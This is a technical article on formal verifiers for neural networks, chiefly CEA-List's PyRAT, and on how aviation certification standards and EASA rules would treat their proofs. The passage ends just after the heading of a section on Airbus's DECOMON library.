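# Neural network verifiers built for certification: PyRAT, DECOMON, Saimple and their use in aviation

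## What a verifier proves and what aviation certification asks of it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a trained neural network over a whole set of inputs. Ordinary testing runs the network on one input at a time and does not check the inputs in between. When a verifier proves a property, there is a mathematical guarantee that no input in the set violates it. Such guarantees are attractive in aviation, where a manufacturer has to persuade an authority that a component is safe before it flies, and where the usual ways of doing so fit machine learning badly.

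Researchers have written dozens of neural network verifiers since the late 2010s, mostly in universities. Three come from organisations closer to the certification of real products. PyRAT comes from CEA-List, the digital technology institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA). DECOMON is an open-source library from the aircraft maker Airbus, which wanted to make proof methods accessible to its own data scientists, according to *CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, the artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse. Saimple is a commercial product of the French company Numalis. The makers of all three tools are aiming at certification, but whether an authority could accept the output of any of them as evidence depends mostly on details that product descriptions leave out.

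### Networks, properties and answers

The easiest networks to verify are feedforward networks with ReLU activations. A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to every entry of the result. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative numbers become zero and positive ones pass unchanged. If h₀ is the input x, layer k computes

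hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training picks the numbers in W and b. Once training stops they stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function F from inputs to outputs.

A property of F has the form "for every input x in X, the output F(x) lies in Y", where the user supplies X and Y. The most common choice is local robustness, where X contains every input within a fixed distance of one given input, and Y contains the outputs that leave the network's decision unchanged. If the given input is a photograph, for example, X might contain every version in which each pixel is at most slightly brighter or darker. Other properties depend on the network's task. The ANITI slides give one for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in which small networks are to replace a large lookup table of manoeuvre advice. Engineers divide the space of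 flight situations into small boxes, and in each box the network may only give advice that the table also gives somewhere in that box. The slides treat checking such properties as a reachability problem, which means finding F(X), the set of outputs the network can produce from X, and checking whether it lies inside Y.

A verifier returns one of four answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for all of X. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. "Unknown" means that the method finished without settling the matter, and "timeout" means that it ran out of time first. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for a proof over infinitely many inputs. A user who relies on "proved" therefore has to trust the verifier, which is why certification standards cover the tool as well as the network.

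### Sound, complete and too large

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The function F is defined over real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so a verifier can be sound for one kind of arithmetic and wrong about the other. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always answers "proved" or "refuted". Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, but it is incomplete and useless.

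Most practical verifiers get their soundness from abstract interpretation, which computes with simple shapes that enclose all the values a program's variables can take. The simplest shapes are intervals. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. The input ranges from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1]. Adding their intervals puts y in [0, 2], which extends past 1.5, so the verifier must return "unknown".

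The requirement does hold, however, because the network computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 here. The interval calculation did not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same x and can never be positive together. Splitting the input range at zero corrects this. For x in [0, 1] the second neuron is always 0 and y lies in [0, 1]; for x in [−1, 0] the first neuron is always 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. Both halves meet the requirement, which proves it for the whole range. Verifiers that use branch and bound automate this process, splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones and solving each. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.8, no splitting would have proved it, and running the network once at x = 1 would have refuted it.

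The example also shows that an enclosure that is too large can prevent the verifier from reaching a conclusion but cannot make its conclusion wrong. If the verifier computes a set R that contains F(X), and R fits inside Y, then F(X) does too, however much larger R is. If R extends outside Y, the part outside may or may not contain real outputs, so the verifier must return "unknown". An enclosure that is even slightly too small is dangerous because it could leave out an output that breaks the requirement. Much of the design of a verifier therefore goes into its abstract domain, the family of shapes it computes with. PyRAT can use zonotopes, which preserve some of the links between neurons that intervals lose, and DECOMON uses linear relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions.

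For ReLU networks, completeness is possible in principle. Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). Once every neuron's state is fixed, F is linear on the matching region of inputs, and linear programming can settle the question there. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ regions, so a program that checks them all will eventually finish. But an ACAS Xu network, which is small by modern standards, has six layers of 50 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ regions are far too many to enumerate. Good solvers skip nearly all of the regions but can still take a long time. The ANITI slides, which do not name the solver they timed, report five days to verify one set of ACAS Xu networks on 304,000 boxes with the speeds of both aircraft held constant, and more than a year for some 36 million boxes with the speeds free to vary. Most tools therefore start with enclosures that are quick to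 compute and keep exact reasoning for the cases that remain.

### How aircraft software wins approval

The ANITI slides define certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. The accepted way to make that argument is to follow mature standards. For airborne software the standard is DO-178C, which has the same content as its European counterpart, ED-12C. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, write these standards jointly, which is why others below also have two names.

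DO-178C relies on development assurance. Nobody can test software long enough to show that it will fail less than once in a billion flight hours, so the standard requires evidence about how developers built it. They write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and test against the requirements while measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. The amount of work depends on the worst consequence of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Neural networks fit this scheme poorly because no single weight traces back to a requirement, and a handful of test runs will exercise nearly every line of the code, which mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions.

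Under DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody checks its output in the ways the standard prescribes. Qualification means showing that the tool can be relied on for that step, and DO-330/ED-215 describes how to do this at five levels. The stricter levels apply to tools such as code generators, which can put an error into the aircraft. A network verifier can at worst miss an error that is already there. If its proofs replace only the check it automates, the lightest level, TQL-5, applies. If the applicant also uses the proofs to justify dropping another activity, such as a batch of tests, the level rises to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

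At TQL-5, the applicant documents what the tool has to do in the project and shows that it does it, treating the tool largely as a black box. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, such as plans and written tool requirements, which a research team may never have produced. At either level, a tool is qualified for its use in a particular project, so no verifier can be qualified for all projects at once, although its maker can prepare a reusable kit of documents and tests.

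EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, and that otherwise the effort should match the risk. A network verifier is ordinary software, so the passage does not cover it, but DO-178C already sets the same test.

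DO-333/ED-216, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, which are analyses based on mathematical proof. It lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis under certain conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, which DO-333 defines much as above, as never asserting a property that may not be true. The applicant must also state and defend every assumption, including those about the target computer and the ranges of the data. DO-333 does not require completeness. An "unknown" result sends the engineer back to testing or to a sharper analysis, whereas a false "proved" could hide a fault in a flying aircraft. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory whatever the proofs cover.

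DO-333 and DO-330 address different failures. A published proof that a method is sound helps with DO-333 but does little for DO-330, because the program that implements the method may have a bug or compute its bounds in rounded arithmetic that the proof ignores. For a neural network, the assumption about the target computer is also less safe than it looks, since the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in different orders.

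### A precedent: Astrée

Abstract interpretation has already moved from university research to flight software once. In 2001, Patrick Cousot, Radhia Cousot and colleagues at the École normale supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, a static analyser (a program that examines other programs without running them). Astrée looks for run-time errors in C code, such as divisions by zero, arithmetic overflows and accesses beyond the end of an array. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, had no such errors. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on a desktop computer. The team then extended Astrée to the software of the A380. The German company AbsInt now sells Astrée with a kit that helps customers qualify it.

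Interval analysis alone raised false alarms on control software, so the team added abstract domains for the constructions Airbus used, including ellipsoids to bound the behaviour of digital filters. They also accounted for floating-point rounding, so that the guarantee covered the program as a computer would run it.

It is less clear how far this precedent applies to neural networks. Everyone agrees that flight software should not divide by zero, so Astrée's users don't have to write that requirement themselves. A network's code could pass the same analysis and still steer a drone towards another aircraft. The properties worth proving about a network concern its outputs, and somebody first has to state them mathematically and argue that they are the right ones.

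### Where a proof fits in learning assurance

EASA addresses the poor fit between neural networks and DO-178C with learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give confidence in a machine-learned component, as development assurance does for ordinary software. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left arm running down from system requirements to code and the right arm running back up through testing at each level. EASA's version has an extra dip in the middle, which makes it a W.

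Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the summary of a research project on machine learning approval that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis carried out for EASA, describe the drawing as two regions with a dashed line between them. Above the line, at the level of the whole system, traditional development assurance still applies. Below it the developers go through steps that suit learning from data:

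1. They turn the requirements for the learned component into data requirements, and they collect and prepare the data.
2. They plan the learning process and train the model.
3. They verify the trained model, which completes the first V.
4. They convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the target hardware.
5. They verify the inference model and integrate it.
6. They check the data and learning steps independently, and then return to ordinary verification against the requirements.

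Galibert and colleagues place checks of robustness and stability at the third, fifth and sixth steps. A verifier could be used at each, but for different purposes. At the third step, it analyses the model roughly as the training software stores it, and a counterexample is easy to act on because the team can still retrain. By the fifth, conversion may have changed the number format or the order of operations, so a proof about the trained model does not automatically hold for the inference model. According to the ANITI slides, the outputs of one converter, a C code generator named ACETONE, differ from those of the training software by around one part in a million. A proof with a wider margin than that would probably still hold after conversion. But the figure is only the largest difference the researchers observed, and a strict argument would need a proven bound.

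The set X also has a place in the W. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, expressed as ranges of inputs, in which the system is meant to work. For ACAS Xu, the ODD amounts to ranges for a few quantities such as distance, angles and speeds, so engineers can divide it into boxes and run a verifier on each one. This doesn't work for a camera that looks for a runway, because no one can write "all images of runways in light rain" as a range for each pixel. Proofs for such systems usually cover small neighbourhoods of particular images, and any claim about the whole ODD depends on the choice of images. Galibert and colleagues sort disturbances to images by level, from single pixels through objects and scenes to whole scenarios. Proofs of local robustness mostly deal with disturbances at or near the pixel level.

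A verifier cannot address large parts of learning assurance. It cannot establish whether the training data represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, or how well the network will perform on average on inputs outside the collected data. These were two of the three subjects of the MLEAP project, and the third was robustness.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The standard meant to cover all this is still a draft. A joint committee of EUROCAE (working group WG-114) and the American engineering society SAE International (committee G-34) has been working since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, which deals with the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. It would sit between the existing standard for aircraft systems and the existing standards for software and electronic hardware, and would follow a learned model from the definition of its ODD to the verification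 of the implemented version.

The publication date of ED-324 keeps moving. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The committee had put a mature draft out for consultation that summer and received extensive comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the date to the third quarter of 2026, while reporting strong agreement on the technical content. In early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* entry still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The companion documents, including supporting information and worked use cases, are due in June 2027. ED-215, the older tool standard, is also due for revision, but EUROCAE does not expect the new edition before 2029. Anyone who qualifies a network verifier in the next few years will therefore probably do so under the 2011 text, which was written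 with compilers and test tools in mind.

EASA is also drafting rules on AI. Its rulemaking task, RMT.0742, responds to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first proposal under the task, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, so the rule and the standard depend on each other to some degree. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, still to come, would apply the general specifications to individual branches of aviation.

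EASA's first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August. The concept paper is guidance and, unlike a regulation, is not binding.

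An applicant who wanted to submit a proof about a neural network in December 2026 would have neither a final EASA rule nor a published industry standard for machine learning to cite. EASA's guidance sets objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper in the German Aerospace Center's repository, reports that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet them. The applicant could therefore propose any verifier, but would have to justify the choice from the general standards and show that the method is sound for the arithmetic used on board and that the program implementing it works.

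## PyRAT: CEA's verifier based on abstract interpretation

CEA-List was already known for software verification when it began work on PyRAT, the Python Reachability Assessment Tool, in 2019. PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, the same principle as Frama-C, CEA-List's platform for analysing C programs, but it analyses a neural network as a sequence of mathematical operations. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) presents PyRAT as the principle behind Frama-C adapted to Python. This is slightly misleading, because PyRAT is written in Python but does not analyse Python programs. Its developers chose the language so that PyRAT would connect easily to the software people use to train networks.

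Most of the public information about how PyRAT works comes from *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* by Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), which was released in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revision adds a section on using the tool, a longer account of applications, and experiments on an industrial network, ACAS Xu and image classifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the current team as Augustin Lemesle, Sasha Cuau, Serge Durand and Tristan Le Gall at CEA-List, and Julien Lehmann at the software company OCamlPro. The source code is closed. CEA licenses the tool, and academics can get a free licence for research.

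### Reading the network and the property

PyRAT takes a network and a property as input. Users normally supply the network in ONNX, an open file format that most training software can export to. PyRAT can also read Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch models, but with more limited support. Properties are usually written in VNN-LIB, a specification language whose syntax is based on the input language of automated theorem provers. Users can also write them in PyRAT's own text format or in Python. In the simplest case, they give an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs. The condition can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

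These formats identify each input and output by its position in one long list. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, for example, becomes 150,528 numbered inputs. A property that refers to the wrong position is still well formed, and PyRAT may well prove it, so somebody has to check that the file expresses the intended requirement.

PyRAT converts the network into its own representation and simplifies it in ways that do not affect the property. It removes redundant layers that only rearrange numbers, and merges each matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it. It also drops a final softmax layer when the property doesn't depend on it. Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so removing it doesn't affect a property about which score is highest.

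Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of a group of numbers, take more work. They are common in image networks and hard to enclose tightly. An earlier tool called DNNV replaced them using the identity

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The last two terms of DNNV's formula always add up to b, so PyRAT uses max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The result is the same, but PyRAT has to enclose only one ReLU instead of three, and each enclosure can lose precision. For groups of more than two values, PyRAT has to apply the formula several times.

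A mistake in parsing or simplification would produce a valid proof about the wrong network, so anyone relying on PyRAT for certification has to trust these steps as much as the mathematics that follows.

PyRAT first looks for a counterexample by running the original model on random points and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs that an optimiser has adjusted to push the network towards a wrong answer. If any of these inputs violates the property, the analysis stops. Otherwise, PyRAT builds a set from the input ranges, passes it through the layers in order, and compares the set of outputs with the property. It then returns "True", "False" with a counterexample, "Unknown" or "Timeout". Any verifier has these four possible answers, under slightly different names.

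### Boxes and zonotopes

Of the sets PyRAT can push through a network, a box takes the least computation. It gives each number its own interval. To multiply a box by a matrix of weights, PyRAT treats positive and negative weights separately, because a negative weight turns an input's upper bound into part of the output's lower bound. ReLU never decreases, so PyRAT only needs to apply it to the two ends of an interval: ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The calculation takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. But a box doesn't record how the numbers depend on each other, which is why interval arithmetic failed on the absolute-value network earlier.

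Zonotopes fix this for linear relations. A zonotope describes each number as a centre β plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁e₁ + αᵢ₂e₂ + … + αᵢₘeₘ

All the numbers share the same symbols, so two numbers that contain e₁ vary together. For example, if x = e₁, then x − x is e₁ − e₁ = 0, where a box would give [−2, 2]. To turn a zonotope back into intervals, PyRAT takes each number's centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. At the start of an analysis, each input with range [l, u] gets its own symbol and becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)e.

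Matrix multiplications, convolutions and additions turn one zonotope into another without any loss. ReLU is linear only on each side of zero. If a neuron's input range [l, u] lies entirely on one side, the ReLU either returns zero or changes nothing, and the zonotope stays exact. If the range includes both signs, the neuron is called unstable, and PyRAT encloses its output with

y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)e, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l)

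and e is a new noise symbol. The line ax + b joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The line ax runs parallel to it through the origin. The graph of the ReLU lies between these two lines, which are a height b apart, and e moves y across the gap.

For l = −1 and u = 1, both a and b equal 1/2, so

y = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4

At x = 1 this allows values from 1/2 to 1, and the true value is 1. At x = −1 it allows values from −1/2 to 0, and the true value is 0. The interval for y is therefore [−1/2, 1], which is wider than the [0, 1] a box gives.

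The zonotope makes up for this when neurons combine. Take the absolute-value network again, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and x in [−1, 1], where boxes could not prove that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1.5. With zonotopes, x = e₁ and

h₁ = e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

h₂ = −e₁/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4

h₁ + h₂ = 1/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/4

The e₁ terms cancel and the output lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range. One pass proves the requirement without splitting the input.

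Neither boxes nor zonotopes always give the tighter bounds, so PyRAT can run several domains side by side and intersect their results. It includes the box domain by default because boxes take little computation. Here the box would raise the lower bound of h₁ from −1/2 to 0.

The same kind of cancellation helps when a property compares two outputs. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the analysis ends with

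y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2

y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁

and the property is y₀ ≤ y₁. As intervals, y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3]. These overlap, so the intervals settle nothing. But the difference y₀ − y₁ is 2e₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0] and is never positive, and this proves the property. To take advantage of this, PyRAT adds one more matrix multiplication to the end of the network, which computes the differences, and rewrites the property in terms of them. Local robustness of a classifier is a property of this kind. With ten classes, PyRAT has to show that nine differences between scores never change sign.

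Zonotopes require a lot of computation in large networks. Each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol that the analysis must track through every later layer, and the computation for an operation grows with the number of symbols multiplied by the number of values. PyRAT can merge symbols to keep their number under a limit that the user sets. Merging widens the set, so the analysis becomes less precise but stays correct.

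### Constrained zonotopes and the dual bound

The zonotope for an unstable ReLU includes points that the ReLU can never produce, such as negative outputs. PyRAT's constrained zonotopes cut these points away. They are ordinary zonotopes with added linear inequalities on the noise symbols, each of the form

Aₖ₁e₁ + Aₖ₂e₂ + … + Aₖₘeₘ + bₖ ≥ 0

For each unstable neuron, PyRAT adds two such inequalities, which express y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. On a plot of y against x, they reduce the parallelogram between the two lines to a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle always has half the area of the parallelogram and is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph.

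The inequalities make the bounds harder to compute because they forbid some combinations of the noise symbols, so adding up absolute values is no longer enough. Finding the smallest value of a number now means minimising a linear expression subject to all the inequalities, and a large network may have many thousands of them. The usual method is to call an outside solver, but Lemesle and colleagues decided against it because solvers scale poorly to large networks and often don't account for their own rounding errors. Those errors may make the reported minimum slightly too high, which could lead to a false proof.

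PyRAT uses the Lagrangian dual of the problem instead. It gives each inequality a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and subtracts λₖ times the left-hand side of the inequality from the expression it wants to minimise. For any permitted combination of noise symbols, the left-hand sides are zero or positive, so the subtraction can only lower the value. PyRAT can therefore drop the inequalities and minimise the new expression over all noise symbols between −1 and 1, knowing that the result is no higher than the true minimum. Without the inequalities the minimum has a simple formula:

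β − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ| − Σₖ λₖbₖ

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound, and the best ones give the exact minimum because the problem is linear. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, using the same optimisers as neural network training. It finds upper bounds in the same way, with the signs reversed.

The single ReLU above is enough to show this. Its output is y = e₁/2 + e₂/4 + 1/4, and the inequality y ≥ 0 has the same expression on its left-hand side. The formula gives these lower bounds for y:

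| Multiplier λ | Lower bound for y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 |
| 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

The true minimum is 0, and λ = 1 gives exactly this bound. The other multipliers give valid but looser bounds, and λ = 2 gives a looser bound than ignoring the inequality. A box would also have given 0 for this one neuron. The dual is useful deeper in the network, where a value depends on many neurons and their inequalities.

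If the optimiser performs badly or stops too early, the result may be "Unknown" but cannot be a false "True". This should appeal to anyone who has to qualify the tool, because the argument for soundness depends on the final evaluation of the formula and not on the complicated optimiser. That evaluation consists of multiplications, additions and absolute values, which PyRAT can round in the safe direction.

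PyRAT also implements hybrid zonotopes, which include noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. These can represent a ReLU network exactly, because such a symbol can record whether a neuron is on or off. Each ReLU adds one of these two-valued symbols, four ordinary ones and three constraints, so the description grows only in proportion to the size of the network. But computing a bound from it requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is much harder than a linear one, and PyRAT would need an outside solver to do it. Lemesle and colleagues say that this works only on small networks so far. PyRAT's other domains include polynomial zonotopes and its own version of DeepPoly, a domain from earlier research that bounds each neuron between linear functions.

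### Splitting undecided problems

When a single pass ends in "Unknown", PyRAT can use branch and bound. One version splits the input ranges, and the other splits on the state of the ReLUs.

When splitting inputs, PyRAT keeps a list of unsettled boxes, starting with only the original input box. It takes a box from the list and analyses it. If the property is false there, the whole analysis ends with "False". If the result is "Unknown", PyRAT cuts the range of one input into equal parts and adds the smaller boxes to the list. If the list runs out, the property holds everywhere and the answer is "True".

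The speed of this process depends on which input PyRAT cuts. Always cutting the input with the widest range is simple but wasteful, since the output may hardly depend on that input. PyRAT's heuristic, ReCIPH, multiplies the width of each input's range by the weights that link the input to the outputs in the abstract domain. If e₀ and e₁ in the earlier example stood for two inputs, e₁ would score zero because it cancels out in y₀ − y₁.

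Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes. An image has thousands of inputs that mostly act together, so splitting one barely improves the bounds, and splitting all of them creates too many boxes to check.

For those networks, PyRAT splits on ReLUs. It picks an unstable neuron and analyses the network twice, once with the neuron off and once with it on. When the neuron is off, PyRAT replaces its output with zero and adds the inequality that its input is at most zero. When it is on, PyRAT sets the output equal to the input and adds the reverse inequality. Either way, the neuron becomes linear and needs no enclosure. A neuron usually depends on many inputs, so one such split constrains many input dimensions at once.

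PyRAT ranks neurons by multiplying an estimate of how much each neuron affects the output by an estimate of how much precision the split would gain at that neuron. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking ignores how fixing one neuron may fix others. In the absolute-value network, for example, switching h₁ on forces x to be positive, which switches h₂ off. They accept this limitation because the estimate is fast, and they plan to improve it.

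Splitting on ReLUs makes PyRAT complete for ReLU networks, because its domains represent the network exactly once every neuron is fixed as on or off. The guarantee does not extend to networks with sigmoid activations, since a sigmoid remains curved however many times PyRAT splits it. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, the dual bound only approaches the true minimum, and outward rounding makes each set slightly too large, so a property that holds with no margin could stay undecided forever. For an engineer, the time limit is the more serious restriction, since each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

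### Networks and properties within its reach

Lemesle and colleagues sort layers into three groups by how PyRAT treats them. Linear layers, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions, can be computed exactly on a zonotope. Layers that only move numbers around, such as reshaping and concatenation, need no calculation. Every other layer needs its own enclosure. PyRAT has enclosures for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, rounding down, conversion between number types, multiplication, division and powers. The network may also contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

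Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues wrote in *CAISAR* (2022) that PyRAT matched the leading tools on ACAS Xu and did better on sigmoid and tanh activations than similar domains in ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich. Support for recurrent networks and transformers is newer and less settled. The team lists both in its 2025 and 2026 competition entries, but in the September 2025 revision of the tool paper it writes that work on them has started and names better support as a future aim.

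PyRAT handles two broad kinds of properties. If the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify what the network must do over whole regions of inputs. One standard ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower. For images, Lemesle and colleagues use local robustness, where the user sets a limit ε on how far each pixel may change. If the network outputs a quantity instead of a class, the property limits how far the output may move. A user can repeat the check with larger values of ε to find how much disturbance the network provably tolerates around a given image.

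CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* goes further and suggests that PyRAT can verify that a network will still recognise road signs in rain or low light. The tool paper doesn't support this for rain. It leaves open the question of how to define meaningful sets of images, which simulators or image generators may one day help answer, and considers only local robustness for now. A uniform loss of brightness would be easier to express because a single number can describe it, but a proof would still cover only darkened versions of the images the user chose.

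In 2026 the team added support for VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the specification language that allows a property to involve several networks, or the same network applied to several inputs. According to the team's entry in the 2026 competition report, zonotopes made this possible because they can track relations across inputs and networks. This could be useful in certification. For instance, an applicant who replaces a network with a smaller one could try to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount anywhere in the operational design domain.

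### Competition results

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them all on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for no answer and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark then gets a score of 100, and the others get scores proportional to their points.

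CEA-List reports that PyRAT came third in 2023, its first year, and second in 2024. In 2025 it was third again, behind α,β-CROWN, a verifier led from the University of Illinois, and NeuralSAT from George Mason University, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. In July 2026 it placed third out of 13 tools in the regular track, and third in the smaller extended track with 478 points out of a possible 600. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the top four in the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems:

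| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

PyRAT left 694 problems, about a fifth, unanswered. It is weakest on large image networks. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters, but only 119 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of those 200. The gap was wider on a new set of 60 deliberately hard image problems, of which PyRAT settled 16 and α,β-CROWN settled 38. However, the proposers had used α,β-CROWN to select those problems, which probably gave that verifier an advantage.

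For certification, the zero in the last column is more interesting than the ranking. It is good evidence, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof would go unnoticed if no tool found one. To catch such errors, Xingjian Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark in 2024 from networks they had trained to have counterexamples that are hard for verifiers to find. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of only two tools found to be correct on it. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this type, but its organisers were still considering whether to use known answers as the ground truth in future years.

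The ranking gives little indication of whether a tool could be qualified. Tool qualification at TQL-4 depends on how a team planned, reviewed and tested its program, which VNN-COMP doesn't assess. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, while PyRAT has been in development for seven years.

It is also unclear how much of PyRAT's record was achieved with its protection against rounding errors. The tool has a mode that rounds every bound outwards, so that a proof holds for the network in real arithmetic, but it works only on CPUs, not GPUs. Users can switch it off to save time, which is useful in a competition with time limits. In its entries in the annual reports, the team describes the mode as a feature but does not say whether it was on during the runs.

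The hardware suggests which of PyRAT's competition answers were sound for floating-point computation. According to the team's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), PyRAT was sound in this sense when it ran on a CPU, and used a GPU for larger networks. The entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) also mentions fast GPU computation for large ReLU networks. In 2025 the team chose a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, so every answer that year could have come from the sound mode. In 2026 it moved to a machine with a GPU, and its entry now limits the claim of floating-point soundness to CPUs, so any proof that PyRAT computed on that GPU lacked this protection. An applicant would want to cite PyRAT's performance in the sound mode, but the competition gives the least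 evidence of it for large image networks, where PyRAT most needs the speed of a GPU.

### Industrial use and the CAISAR platform

PyRAT's first industrial user outside aviation was probably Technip Energies, an engineering company that works on offshore platforms. The company had a neural network for detecting failures in the mooring lines that hold a floating platform in place. It asked CEA-List to help show that the network works correctly, copes with imprecise sensor data and resists cyberattacks. The two organisations defined formal safety properties for the network, and PyRAT verified them. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs were structured data, so it is possible to specify the correct output in advance for a whole region of inputs.

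The other uses mostly concern images. Renault used PyRAT to assess a network that inspects welds on a production line. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, used it to obtain guarantees of local robustness for large image classifiers with colour inputs of up to 224 by 224 pixels. Airbus has used it on a collision-avoidance network for drones.

In each of these projects, somebody had to turn a requirement into a file that PyRAT could read, and the standard format, VNN-LIB, added avoidable risk. Ladner and colleagues explain that its first version had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools came to accept subtly different versions of the language. In principle, two verifiers could interpret the same file as different properties. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, strict typing and ready-made parsers in several programming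 languages.

CEA-List addresses this problem with CAISAR, an open-source platform that Girard-Satabin and colleagues introduced in 2022. Users write a property once in WhyML, a specification language from conventional software verification, and CAISAR passes it to a verifier. CAISAR works closely with PyRAT, and its higher-level language can express more kinds of property than the usual safety and robustness ones. In CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks*, Girard-Satabin argues that the specification of neural networks has to be handled at the level of the programming language itself. A reviewer who knows aircraft but not verifiers would find it easier to check a requirement written in terms of distances and speeds than one written in terms of input number three, but someone then also has to trust the program that translates one into the other.

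## DECOMON: Airbus's open library for bounding network outputs

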